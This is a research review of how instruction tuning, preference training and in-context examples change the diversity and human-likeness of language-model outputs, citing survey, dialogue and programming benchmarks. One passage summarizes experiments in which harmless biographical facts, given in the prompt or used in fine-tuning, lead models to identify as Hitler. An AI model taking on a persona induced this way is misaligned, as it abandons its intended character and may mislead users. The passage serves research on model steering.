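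Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the diversity of a broad starting model but restored some of the diversity of a narrow one. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since two related teacher models produce more uniform text than many sources do. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, including whether they contain written-out reasoning, and the researchers didn't train models that differed only in the number of teachers.

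The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety mainly because the training changed them so little, so their result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K math problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half of the time.

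The averages over all 15 tasks show the same split between wording and meaning as the story-writing results. Semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. Lexical diversity rose from 0.42 to about 0.58 in both, although it fell on five tasks: one kind of news summary, two sets of math problems and two sets of programming problems.

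Temperature doesn't explain why the later models were less diverse. The base model's diversity was 0.37 at its recommended settings and 0.32 at the shared settings, so comparing the models at the shared settings, if anything, understates the loss.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning first caused the narrowing, by making the Think models answer directly. They report that this restored no diversity on any task and conclude that the narrowing is in the weights. Their scores support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. On all three summary tasks, the final Think model's semantic diversity roughly doubled without the reasoning. The summaries also got much worse. On one task, the rate at which the AI judge preferred them to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%.

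### Better where people agree, worse where they differ

These measurements cover diversity, but not how closely the models' answers match people's. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests that with multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and similar material. A model predicts what share of a group chose each option. It scores 100 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than giving every option the same share. The score is based on total variation, so it measures distribution match.

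The researchers compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They grouped the questions by how much people disagreed, measured as the entropy of their answers divided by the maximum possible. This runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when people divide evenly among the options. Where people largely agreed, instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and instruction tuning made the predictions worse above an entropy of about 0.8, which is close to that of a yes-or-no question on which people split 75 to 25 (0.81).

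The correlation between disagreement and improvement was −0.94. It is this strong partly because it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, which hide how much individual questions vary.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each kind of training penalizes. Next-token training penalizes a model for missing things people write. Reward training penalizes it for producing responses that score badly, but penalizes it much less for leaving out good ones.

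The researchers also estimated how much of instruction tuning's effect came from narrower predictions. Instruction tuning raised the score by 4.72 points overall. Narrower predictions lowered it by 1.74 points, while everything else, such as better understanding of the task, raised it by 6.46. These estimates rely on a statistical model of existing systems, so they are less certain than results from an experiment that changed only the narrowness.

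The researchers also used different methods to get predictions from base and instruction-tuned models. For base models, they read off the probability of each option as the next token. They asked instruction-tuned models to write down percentages, because reading off probabilities gave much worse results for those models, often worse than assuming an even split. Part of the 6.46-point gain may therefore come from this difference in method.

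An instruction-tuned model may correctly estimate that 30% of a group would choose an option, yet choose that option in almost none of 100 sampled replies. SimBench gives the model credit for the estimate, so for anyone who simulates people by sampling replies, the damage from instruction tuning is probably greater than the benchmark's main scores suggest.

Results for the older OLMo 2 family suggest that preference training doesn't always worsen distribution match, even though it tends to reduce diversity:

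| OLMo 2 model size | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

DPO lowered the score of the smallest model but raised the scores of the two larger ones. All the models after the base stage wrote down percentages, so the way of asking doesn't explain this difference. An "instruction-tuned" starting model could therefore score well above or well below its base version, depending on its size and which training stage it has reached.

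### How much of the lost variety was useful

Diversity can fall because a model stops producing bad outputs, which is not a loss. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that this explains much of the decline, and that assistants fit into one long answer what a base model would spread over several shorter ones.

They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, another Meta model, with its chat version. Of the questions, 434 covered controversial topics, such as whether the wage gap is a myth, and 50 asked for advice, suggestions or broad information. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were about 11 times as long as the base model's. The average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, so the answers were less diverse. Their helpfulness, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5, rose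 from 2.2 to 4.8.

To find out what the chat model's answers left out, Lake and colleagues drew five base-model answers for each chat answer. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully the chat answer covered its content. Base answers with content the chat answer left out tended to be unhelpful, and the chat answer made most of the points in the helpful ones.

They then sorted the answers to the controversial questions by the side they took. Most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and did so more consistently across samples. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

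The evidence fits their argument, but it comes from one pair of small, old models and relies heavily on GPT-4's judgment. GPT-4 is a chat assistant, so it may undervalue a blunt, one-sided answer that a person would find useful.

The Olmo 3 study allows a more direct test on tasks where a program can check the output. If quality control explained the whole loss, the base model's correct outputs would be no more varied than those of the final model. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a required format. MBPP and HumanEval are programming tasks, and the others are math. The last column divides the loss of diversity among correct outputs by the loss among all outputs:

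| Task | Base, all outputs | Base, correct only | Instruct, all outputs | Instruct, correct only | Share of loss not explained by removing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
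| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Quality control explains almost all of the loss on HumanEval, but less than half on each of the other five tasks. (Karouzos and colleagues' text gives 38% as the unexplained share for MBPP. Their scores give 62%, so 38% appears to be the explained share.)

These percentages are approximate. The researchers could measure diversity among correct outputs only for prompts with at least two correct outputs. The base model makes more mistakes, so its figures cover fewer prompts, and probably easier ones.

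The test also doesn't settle this for the open-ended questions that Lake and colleagues studied, where no program can mark an answer as correct. On questions about contested values, the final Think and Instruct models had lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. Some views may have disappeared, or every answer may now cover all of them, which would also make the answers resemble one another. Distinguishing these cases would require counting the separate views across all of each model's answers.

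One answer that covers every view may be more useful to a person who wants advice than five that each cover one. But it doesn't suit a researcher who wants to imitate the commenters under a politician's post, because real commenters usually take a side. A model that always answers with a balanced summary fails to match both the variety and the content of their comments.

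## How in-context examples change output, and why it can be varied but off target

A language model's training text comes from many kinds of sources, such as news reports, customer-service chats and arguments under politicians' posts. A prompt rarely makes clear which of these the next line should resemble. One account of in-context learning treats each example in the prompt as evidence about which source the text should resemble.

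### Examples as evidence about the source

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". The first two lines make one pattern, a name followed by a nationality, far more probable than the many other ways the text could continue, so the early OpenAI model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

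If z stands for a possible source, the general formula is

P(output | prompt) = Σ_z P(z | prompt) × P(output | z, prompt)

The first factor, P(z | prompt), is the model's "belief" about the source, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible source. The second factor describes how a given source would write. Sampling from this mixture is like drawing a source according to those probabilities and then writing as that source would.

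Each example changes the belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a source (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by how many times more probable the example is under that source than under the alternatives. Suppose each of the commenters' real replies is twice as probable under their style as under any other, so each example doubles the odds of their style. If that style starts with a probability of 0.1, its odds are 1 to 9. Three examples raise the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 0.47, and five raise them to 32 to 9, a probability of 0.78. If the starting probability is 0.001, five examples raise it to only 0.03.

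The table follows two invented models. The broad model starts with ten sources at 10% each, one of which is the commenters' style. The assistant-like model starts with 99.9% on an assistant's voice and 0.1% on the commenters' style. The effective number of sources is calculated the same way as the effective number of answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Broad model: replies in the commenters' style | Broad model: effective sources | Assistant-like model: replies in the commenters' style | Assistant-like model: effective sources |
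|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 47% | 4.0 | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 78% | 1.6 | 3% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 99% | 1.0 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 15 | 100% | 1.0 | 97% | 1.1 |

With three examples, more than half of the broad model's replies still come from the nine wrong sources, so its output is varied and partly off target. This is what one would expect from a base model with a short prompt.

An instruction-tuned model's output can be both uniform and off target. Even after five examples, the assistant-like model gives 97 out of 100 replies in the assistant's voice. The replies may all be grammatical, relevant and polite, but they resemble one another and few sound like the commenters.

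Further examples always make the broad model's responses less varied. The assistant-like model's responses first become more varied, because the commenters' style starts to mix with its default voice, and then less varied once that style replaces the default. Adding examples can therefore increase or decrease diversity, depending on the model's initial behavior and how many examples it already has.

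The table is calculated as if every wrong source loses probability at the same rate. In practice, a source that resembles the commenters, such as people who argue about football, would make the commenters' replies almost as probable as the right source does, so it would lose probability slowly. Many of the off-target replies would then be close to what the commenters would write.

### Whether real models update beliefs this way

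Researchers dispute how well this account describes real models. Xie and colleagues proved a version of it for training text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random text generators. In their proof, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. They assume that the model has learned the training text perfectly, and that the source behind the examples is among those in the training text and distinct enough from the others. They also trained small models on this kind of artificial text, and the models learned from examples in the prompt.

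*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. The theorem is also about the top prediction, so it doesn't directly show that a model's whole spread of outputs approaches the source's.

The main challenge comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested a consequence of Bayes' rule called the martingale property. Suppose a model sees the results of 50 coin flips and then generates more flips itself. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the model's predictions:

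P(flip 51 | first 50 flips) = P(flip 50 + k | first 50 flips), for every k

When the models generated 25 more flips, most stayed within the range a Bayesian calculation would give, although GPT-4 often didn't. When they generated 100 more, they fell outside the range more often. Most models also failed a similar test with numbers drawn from a bell curve. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

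Those models, which also included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now old. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) found that language models still generally violate Bayes' rule when they update without reasoning first. They did far better with reasoning, and with code they could closely approximate even answers that have no exact formula. But the study tested the probabilities that models stated, and a model that calculates the correct probability of each source may still write in its default voice.

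The two profiles require only that the model gradually gives more weight to sources that fit the examples, and that a lopsided initial weighting takes more examples to overturn. Exact Bayesian inference isn't necessary. Experiments on base and instruction-tuned models can test whether the expected pattern appears.

### How well models follow new information in the prompt

Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks, to measure in-context steerability, a model's ability to override its default output based on examples in the prompt. In one task, a model sees a person's answers to some survey questions and predicts that person's next answer. In others, it continues a series of random draws or a set of poems in a particular form. General knowledge is of limited help because the information about the particular person or series is in the prompt.

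In a comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning often lowered accuracy on tasks with a limited set of answers. It significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33, which leaves one comparison unaccounted for. Two of the 7 gains were on predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, a task close to what instruction tuning trains for.

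An unsuitable prompt format is unlikely to explain the losses. The researchers tried three formats with the instruction-tuned models and kept the best result, but tried only one with the base models. The instruction-tuned models also kept their general ability to use examples. On eight standard tests of knowledge and skill, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

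Instruction tuning affected the model's probabilities more than its accuracy. On the survey task, which draws on the World Values Survey, the base version of Gemma predicted a person's answer correctly 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 40.4%. But average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to less than 2%. The instruction-tuned model's best guess was nearly as good, but the model gave far too little probability to the alternatives.

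Loss on free text showed the same pattern. It was worse after instruction tuning in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in only 2.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create very strong priors, train too much on tasks with one right answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks, but they didn't test these explanations. The first matches the assistant-like model in the table and implies that enough examples should overcome the default. The experiment can't show whether they do, because each description and its examples had to fit within 1,024 tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models accept.

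### Valid, varied, or both

To measure diversity directly, Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks that have many correct answers and that a program can check. They drew 100 outputs per task from each model at a temperature of 1. The table shows the average yield, the number of distinct valid outputs among the 100, over the three model families:

| What the prompt contained | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
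|---|---|---|
| A description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Both | 44.2 | 20.7 |

When prompted with only a description, the instruction-tuned models had a higher yield than the base models. More than 70% of their outputs were valid, though many were duplicates. The base models produced varied outputs, but fewer than 20% of them were valid.

With three examples in the prompt, the order reversed, and the base models produced more distinct valid answers than the instruction-tuned models. Their outputs were still less often valid, but they repeated themselves much less. This fits the mixture account, in which examples steer a broad model away from irrelevant sources but leave it several ways of answering. The examples also nearly doubled the instruction-tuned models' yield of distinct valid answers, though it remained far below that of the base models.

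A check with human judges gave similar results. The researchers took 200 open-ended requests that people might make to a chatbot and drew four responses to each from the Gemma models. With four sample chats in the prompt, the base model gave valid responses more than 40% of the time. The instruction-tuned model did so more often, but the base model had a higher yield on both sets of requests. The base model is the better choice here for someone who will read every output and discard the bad ones, but clearly not for someone who will use the first response.

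Variety among valid answers is also weak evidence that their proportions are right. Sorensen and colleagues tested this on seven datasets, mostly of human opinions and ratings, with a description but no examples in the prompt. They considered only the probabilities of valid answers, rescaled them to add up to 1, and compared them with the real proportions. The base model was closer than its instruction-tuned version in 20 of 21 comparisons. On questions from international opinion surveys, for instance, Gemma's Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.09 before instruction tuning and 0.27 after.

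However, the base models put only about half of their total probability on valid answers, and the rescaling hides this. About half of the outputs sampled directly from them would not have answered the question. The instruction-tuned models nearly always gave an answer, but in worse proportions.

### Imitating people in five collections of dialogue

Kang and colleagues applied the mixture formula to speakers, with z as the speaker's state, including personality, mood and goals. The conversation so far is the evidence, since it contains the speaker's earlier messages. Their prompts therefore contain samples of someone's writing instead of separate worked examples.

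The researchers used five collections: Reddit discussions, two sets of real chatbot conversations (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), requests for hotels, restaurants and similar services (MultiWOZ), and travel planning (DialOp). For each conversation, each model generated eight versions of a person's next message. The prompt was the conversation alone for base models, with an added instruction to continue as the user for instruction-tuned models.

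The results for Qwen2.5 14B are typical, except for one figure. In each cell, the base model comes first and the instruction-tuned model second:

| Collection | Perplexity on the real messages (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) | Vendi score out of 8 (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 12.9 / 32.2 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 6.4 / 4.1 |
| WildChat | 3.8 / 5.9 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 6.1 / 4.0 |
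| LMSYS-Chat | 3.5 / 12.6 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 6.2 / 3.7 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.1 / 20.1 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 4.9 / 2.6 |
| DialOp | 12.3 / 57.3 | 0.56 / 0.40 | 6.3 / 3.5 |

Across six pairs of models and five collections, the base model had lower perplexity on the real messages and a higher Vendi score in all 30 comparisons, and a higher MAUVE score in 28. Both exceptions were Qwen2.5 models on MultiWOZ, where people mostly state what they need and ask for details, so a less varied model may be at less of a disadvantage. Lexical diversity had an exception on WildChat, where the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small 24B had a lower self-BLEU score than its base version, so its wording was more varied although its meaning was less varied.

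The Vendi scores probably understate the gap, because the researchers removed exact duplicates before they calculated them.

The base models did better on both diversity and closeness to people, which seems to contradict the idea that prompted base models are off target. But MAUVE pools messages from many conversations, so it can miss replies that don't suit their own conversation. Kang and colleagues note that base models sometimes go off topic and lose track of a person's intentions over a long conversation. Each conversation also had only one real message to compare against, so it's unclear whether a Vendi score of 6.4 is about right or more varied than people would be.

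Perplexity offers some evidence, since it should be about the same on a model's own messages as on people's. Kang and colleagues describe the two values as nearly equal for base models, but in their full results, base models had higher perplexity on their own messages in 26 of 30 cases. Mistral Small 24B's perplexity on Reddit was 17.2 on its own messages and 10.7 on people's, and on WildChat it was 9.0 and 3.6. This resembles the scattered model in the invented survey, whose entropy was higher than its loss on people's answers. The instruction-tuned models had lower perplexity on their own messages in 27 of 30 cases, like the collapsed model.

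The base models may therefore be somewhat over-dispersed, but the comparison is imperfect because long messages count for more in these averages, and people may paste long, predictable passages into chatbots.

One travel-planning conversation includes an example of a valid but off-target reply. The user had a list of private preferences, including outdoor seating, and the assistant opened by asking how they were. The real person replied "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model's reply was almost the same. The instruction-tuned model's reply was a request for recommendations that immediately mentioned COVID precautions and outdoor seating. That reply is accurate and clear, but people rarely talk like that. Instruction-tuned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

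### How many examples it takes

If every example doubled the odds, ten would be enough to raise a source from a probability of 0.001 to about one half. Real examples overlap, so later ones usually add less. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models this by letting the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, N:

log-odds of the source = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

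Here b is the starting log-odds, γ the strength of the evidence, and α how quickly further examples lose value. The resulting probability follows an S-shaped curve. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives the tipping point, where the probability reaches one half, as

N\* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

With α = 0, a source that starts at 0.1 reaches the tipping point after just over three examples, and one that starts at 0.001 reaches it after ten. If α is 0.5 and the first example still doubles the odds, they need about 10 and 99 examples. A modest loss of value per example can therefore make five examples nearly useless against a strong default.

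Sometimes, however, a few examples are enough, even with an instruction-tuned model. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe prompting Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with questions and answers that gave harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace, but not his name. They then asked the model for its name, its parents' names and similar details. With about six facts, half of the answers identified the model as Hitler, and with 15 nearly all did. The S-shaped curve fit the results well.

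The method failed with up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds. Berczi and colleagues suggest that it works only if the examples point to a coherent persona that is common in the training text. That would explain the sharp shift for a famous person. Thousands of documents connect the facts to one identity, so the model needs only enough evidence to select it.

Ordinary people have no such place in the training text. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested whether assistants could imitate more than 400 everyday authors from five samples of their writing. They also gave the models a summary of what each new text should say. A classifier then tried to identify the author, and the score is how often the right person was among its top five guesses. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, the results were:

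| Kind of text | No examples | Five examples | The author's real writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Reddit posts | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% |

The examples helped with every type of writing, but a large gap remained for informal writing. The high score for news without any examples probably reflects the journalists' regular subjects, which can be inferred from the summary. Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made very little difference. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The study used a temperature of 0, so it measures closeness to a target but not diversity.

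The mixture formula may explain this plateau. Examples can change the weights of sources the model already has, but those sources may not include a blogger's personal style. In that case, more examples only add weight to the nearest available style, without bringing the output closer to the blogger's. A large α, which means that each new example adds rapidly less evidence, would produce a similar plateau over such a small range.

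More context about a person doesn't reliably help a model predict their opinions either. In *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how individuals reason, the full interview improved estimates of a person's current views by 5.2 points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The interview barely affected predictions of how those views would change. The paper attributes this to later remarks diluting the decisive reasons, which people often give early.

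### When the output copies the examples

A model can also use examples by repeating parts of them, without inferring anything about their source. *Belief or Circuitry?* contrasts two possible explanations of in-context learning, one in which the model accumulates evidence about a hidden structure and one in which it just copies recent tokens.

Copying makes output less varied, the opposite of what a broad mixture does. Suppose a model copies one of its five examples at random half of the time and otherwise writes something new that never repeats. The chance that two outputs match is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the effective number of outputs is 1/0.05 = 20. With only one example to copy, it is 4. The copies sound like the commenters because commenters wrote them, but a reply to one politician's post may make no sense under another.

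*Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025), a survey of work on artificial training data, reports that prompts with a few examples tend to keep output on target but risk near-duplicates, while prompts without examples allow more variety and more irrelevant text. But it also cites a study in which repeating one prompt without examples gave the least diverse data. Both findings can hold if the models differ, because a model with a strong default style will be repetitive until something in the prompt changes that style.

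How much a model copies also depends on its training. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models, mainly for translation, with example translations in the prompt. To detect blind copying, they added a paraphrase of the sentence to be translated to the examples, then shuffled the translations so that each was paired with the wrong sentence. A model that matches inputs should reproduce the wrong translation paired with the paraphrase, while a model that copies blindly may reproduce any of the translations. Models trained only with closely similar examples copied blindly more often than those trained with random ones.

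This test was deliberately unnatural and measured copying and accuracy, not response diversity. But it suggests that models learn to copy when the examples in training nearly always contain the answer, because copying is then an easy way to lower the loss.

Similar examples can cause problems even without fine-tuning. When Wang, Tripto and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the new text instead of random ones, the share of texts that the classifier traced to the right author fell from 69% to 36% for emails and from 35% to 17% for Reddit posts. They think a narrow set of samples shows too little of an author's range. But a separate measure, based on word categories and sentence patterns, hardly changed, so the harm may be specific to the features the classifier had learned to use.

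*Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) chose varied real examples for prompts that generate radiology notes. The generated notes were closer to real ones than notes from prompts without examples. This shows that the examples helped, but not that varied examples work better than random ones.

### How this differs from changing the weights

Fine-tuning and in-context examples can both shift a model toward the same source, but they leave it in different internal states. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* (2026) examined the internal representations, or patterns of numbers computed from the input, of medium-sized models. In-context learning preserved rich information about the input, but earlier training kept a stronger influence. Fine-tuning suppressed features irrelevant to the task.

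The loss of features during fine-tuning could help explain the difference in output. A prompted model still represents details that suggest other topics, tones and kinds of text, and its old priors still favor some of them. After fine-tuning, fewer of those alternatives may affect the output. The study suggests that the loss of features may be why fine-tuning generalizes worse when examples are few, but it doesn't establish a link with response diversity.

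Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to use examples in its prompt. In the translation experiments by Malu and colleagues, a base model given a very similar example did better than the same model given that example after ordinary fine-tuning. Training with random examples in the prompt didn't prevent this. The random examples were little help, and the models' ability to use examples declined steadily during training.

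Berczi and colleagues propose putting both methods on one scale:

log-odds of a persona = starting value + shift from fine-tuning + shift from examples

To test how the shifts interact, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts and then filled the prompt with ordinary assistant answers, which are evidence against the persona. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and its answers to unrelated questions were rated lower than before. The assistant answers in the prompt recovered 68% of that drop in ratings. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the same kind of prompt recovered only 14% of the drop.

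## How fine-tuning moves output toward the target, and when it narrows it

Fine-tuning changes a model's default output, while examples in a prompt have to outweigh it. Several studies have found that fine-tuned models give less varied answers than their starting models or than people, although in principle their answers should vary as much as people's do.

### Why the ideal result is as varied as the target

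As before, p(a) is the share of people who give answer a, and q(a) is the model's probability of giving it. Over the whole target population, the average loss that fine-tuning lowers is the cross-entropy:

L(q) = −Σₐ p(a) log q(a)

Adding and subtracting Σₐ p(a) log p(a) splits this into two parts:

L(q) = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a) + Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Training can't change H(p), the entropy of people's answers. KL(p ‖ q), the divergence from the target distribution to the model's, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer as often as people do.

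In the invented survey (A 50%, B 30%, C 20%), H(p) is 1.03, so 0.58 of the scattered model's 1.61 loss is divergence.

The divergence averages over people's answers, so it penalizes a model heavily for leaving out something people say. A model that gives 10% of its probability to answers nobody gives, and divides the rest in people's proportions, has a divergence of 0.11. A model that gives C a probability of only 0.1%, and divides the rest between A and B in the right proportions, has a divergence of 0.88. Training with this loss therefore discourages a model from dropping rarer answers.

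This ideal depends on a large, fair sample of the target, training that reaches the lowest loss, and sampling at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a perfect copy of the survey has 2 effective answers instead of 2.63, and at 0 it looks completely collapsed.

### How a limited training set changes diversity

Real training sets are samples, and a different sample would produce a slightly different model. Skobelev and colleagues average over many such training runs to find out where a gap in diversity comes from. If b(a) is the model's average error on answer a over all runs, the expected gap between the model's collision probability and the target's is

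E[C(q)] − C(p) = Σₐ Var(q(a)) + Σₐ b(a)² + 2 Σₐ p(a) b(a)

The variance term measures how much the runs differ from one another, and the squared-bias term measures the errors they share. Neither can be negative, so both make the output more repetitive than the target. The last term, the cross term, is positive if the model gives too much probability to common answers, and negative if it gives too much to rare ones or to answers that nobody gives.

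Three models of the invented survey show how the terms combine:

| Invented model | Variance | Squared bias | Cross term | Collision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed: always answers A | 0 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Scattered: gives 40% of its probability to answers nobody gives | 0 | 0.14 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Copies the proportions among ten randomly chosen people | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The last model is not systematically biased toward A or B, because some samples of ten people contain too many A's and others too many B's, and these errors cancel out on average. But almost every sample is more lopsided than the population, so the model is slightly too repetitive. With 100 people, the gap falls to 0.006.

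Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

A collision probability is an average over pairs of answers, where a pair scores 1 if its answers match and 0 otherwise. Replacing people's pairs with the model's can change this average by at most the total variation between the two distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to the square root of half the divergence. The divergence for pairs is twice that for single answers, which gives the formula. The proof also works for similarity scores between 0 and 1.

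A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1. For the invented survey, that guarantees at least 2.1 effective answers, compared with people's 2.63. The guarantee is much weaker for open-ended tasks. If people give 100 equally common answers, their collision probability is 0.01, and a model with a divergence of 0.01 could have as few as 9 effective answers.

Length weakens the guarantee further, because the divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 30-token reply totals 0.3, which allows a gap of 0.55. At 100 tokens the allowed gap reaches 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The theorem explains why a good enough fit must have the right diversity, but for long text it can't show that a particular model fits well enough.

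### Tests on artificial languages, surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues tested the formula by training small models on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 models at each of 100 training-set sizes.

In one language, the models started from random weights and were far too varied, with an average collision ratio of 0.24. They were still too varied after training on the smallest sets, but too repetitive after training on most of the larger ones. A model can therefore go from too varied to too repetitive as the training set grows, before it approaches the target. In the other language, the models had first learned to favor 32 common tokens, so they started out too repetitive, with a ratio of 5.2. The ratio was still 4.5 with 500 training sequences. In both languages, variance and squared bias caused most of the excess repetition.

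The main experiment used three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), both from the United States, and the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers many countries. The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on individual respondents' answers. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then gave a question with lettered options. Training sets ranged from 8 examples to 4.7 million.

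For each question and demographic group with at least 60 respondents, the researchers compared the model's collision probability with the share of pairs of respondents who agreed. They calculated the model's value from the probabilities of the option letters, which is equivalent to sampling among those options at a temperature of 1. The table shows median collision ratios for GSS, WVS and ANES, in that order, after three passes through the training data:

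| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | Highest at any training-set size | With all the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 / 2.42 / 2.05 | 1.95 / 1.92 / 1.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 / 2.92 / 2.53 | 2.19 / 2.72 / 2.43 | 1.01 / 1.01 / 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 / 2.02 / 1.77 | 1.18 / 1.76 / 1.97 | 1.00 / 1.01 / 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 / 1.04 / 1.10 | 2.22 / 1.39 / 1.34 | 0.99 / 1.02 / 1.01 |

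Three of the four models started with mode collapse on every survey, with ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Qwen3.5 2B started near 1, and fine-tuning on small training sets made it worse. On the GSS it lost more than half of its effective answers before it recovered. Qwen3.5 4B also got worse at first on ANES. When the researchers stopped training early to limit overfitting, the ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for all twelve combinations of model and survey beyond about 3,000 training examples.

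The GSS has 376 questions, so that is only about eight answers per question. A model that just copied the proportions among eight people would have an expected ratio of 1.2 in the invented survey. The fine-tuned models probably did better because they could apply what they learned from one question to others.

The content of the answers improved too. With all the training data, the median total variation from people's answers fell to between 0.06 and 0.11, from between 0.32 and 0.76 at the start. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 2B had almost exactly the right diversity, but it would typically have had to change about a third or more of its answers to match people's proportions.

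These comparisons included some respondents whose answers the models had trained on. For respondents used in neither training nor the checks made during training, the median ratios were slightly higher, at 1.03 to 1.08. Total variation was 0.19 to 0.28, but part of that is noise because some of these groups contained only five people.

The researchers then tested programs, using about 1.8 million accepted Python solutions to programming-contest problems. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. To compare two programs, the researchers converted each into a syntax tree, which represents its structure without variable names or formatting, and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The medians below compare each model with itself on the same problems:

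| Starting model | Collision ratio before | Collision ratio after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |

Fine-tuning made the two Gemma models more varied and the two Qwen models less varied, which brought all four closer to the human level of variety. Narrowing was an improvement for the Qwen models because they started out more varied than people. Their starting figures are less reliable, however, because the comparison excludes programs that Python can't parse. Qwen3.5 4B also wrote out its reasoning by default and the smaller Qwen model did not, so the two started under different conditions.

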